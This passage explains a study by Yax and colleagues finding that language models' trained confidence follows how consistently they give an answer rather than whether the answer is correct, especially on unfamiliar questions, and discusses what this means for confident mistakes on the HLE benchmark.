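Output consistency and accuracy can be very different. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to option A and 1% to each of the other three. Its output consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if A is correct and 0.01 if B is. A prediction of accuracy based on consistency would therefore be equally high for a firm misconception and for solid knowledge.

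On the medical questions, one model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model strongly overestimated its chance of success on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. It never predicted a chance below 25%, the level of random guessing, though its accuracy on many questions was far lower. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

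The difference came from familiarity with the questions, not from arithmetic itself. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on similar arithmetic, but their confidence followed consistency when they were tested on science or medicine. Across the tests, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency. Models also learned to follow consistency earlier in training.

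Yax and colleagues compare the two abilities to judging oneself from the inside and from the outside. A model can use the strength of its preference for an answer on any question. But to predict its accuracy, it needs experience of how it performs on similar questions, much as an observer might learn that a friend is good at history and bad at geography. The researchers suggest that the consistency signal generalises because a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth. Training text contains errors, so a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

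General calibration training may do little to reduce confident mistakes on HLE. HLE's filter probably favoured questions with a tempting wrong answer. If training has taught a model only to base its confidence on how consistently it gives an answer, the model would remain confident in a wrong answer it strongly prefers. Training on HLE-like questions would probably lower its confidence, but the model could do this by learning that it usually fails on such questions, as HTC apparently did, without learning to recognise individual mistakes.

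The study is only indirect evidence about the models at the top of the leaderboard, because the models it tested were far smaller, chose from fixed options and answered without reasoning first. A model that reasons through a problem can find a contradiction that its initial preference didn't indicate. Yax and colleagues suggest testing reasoning tasks and larger models next.
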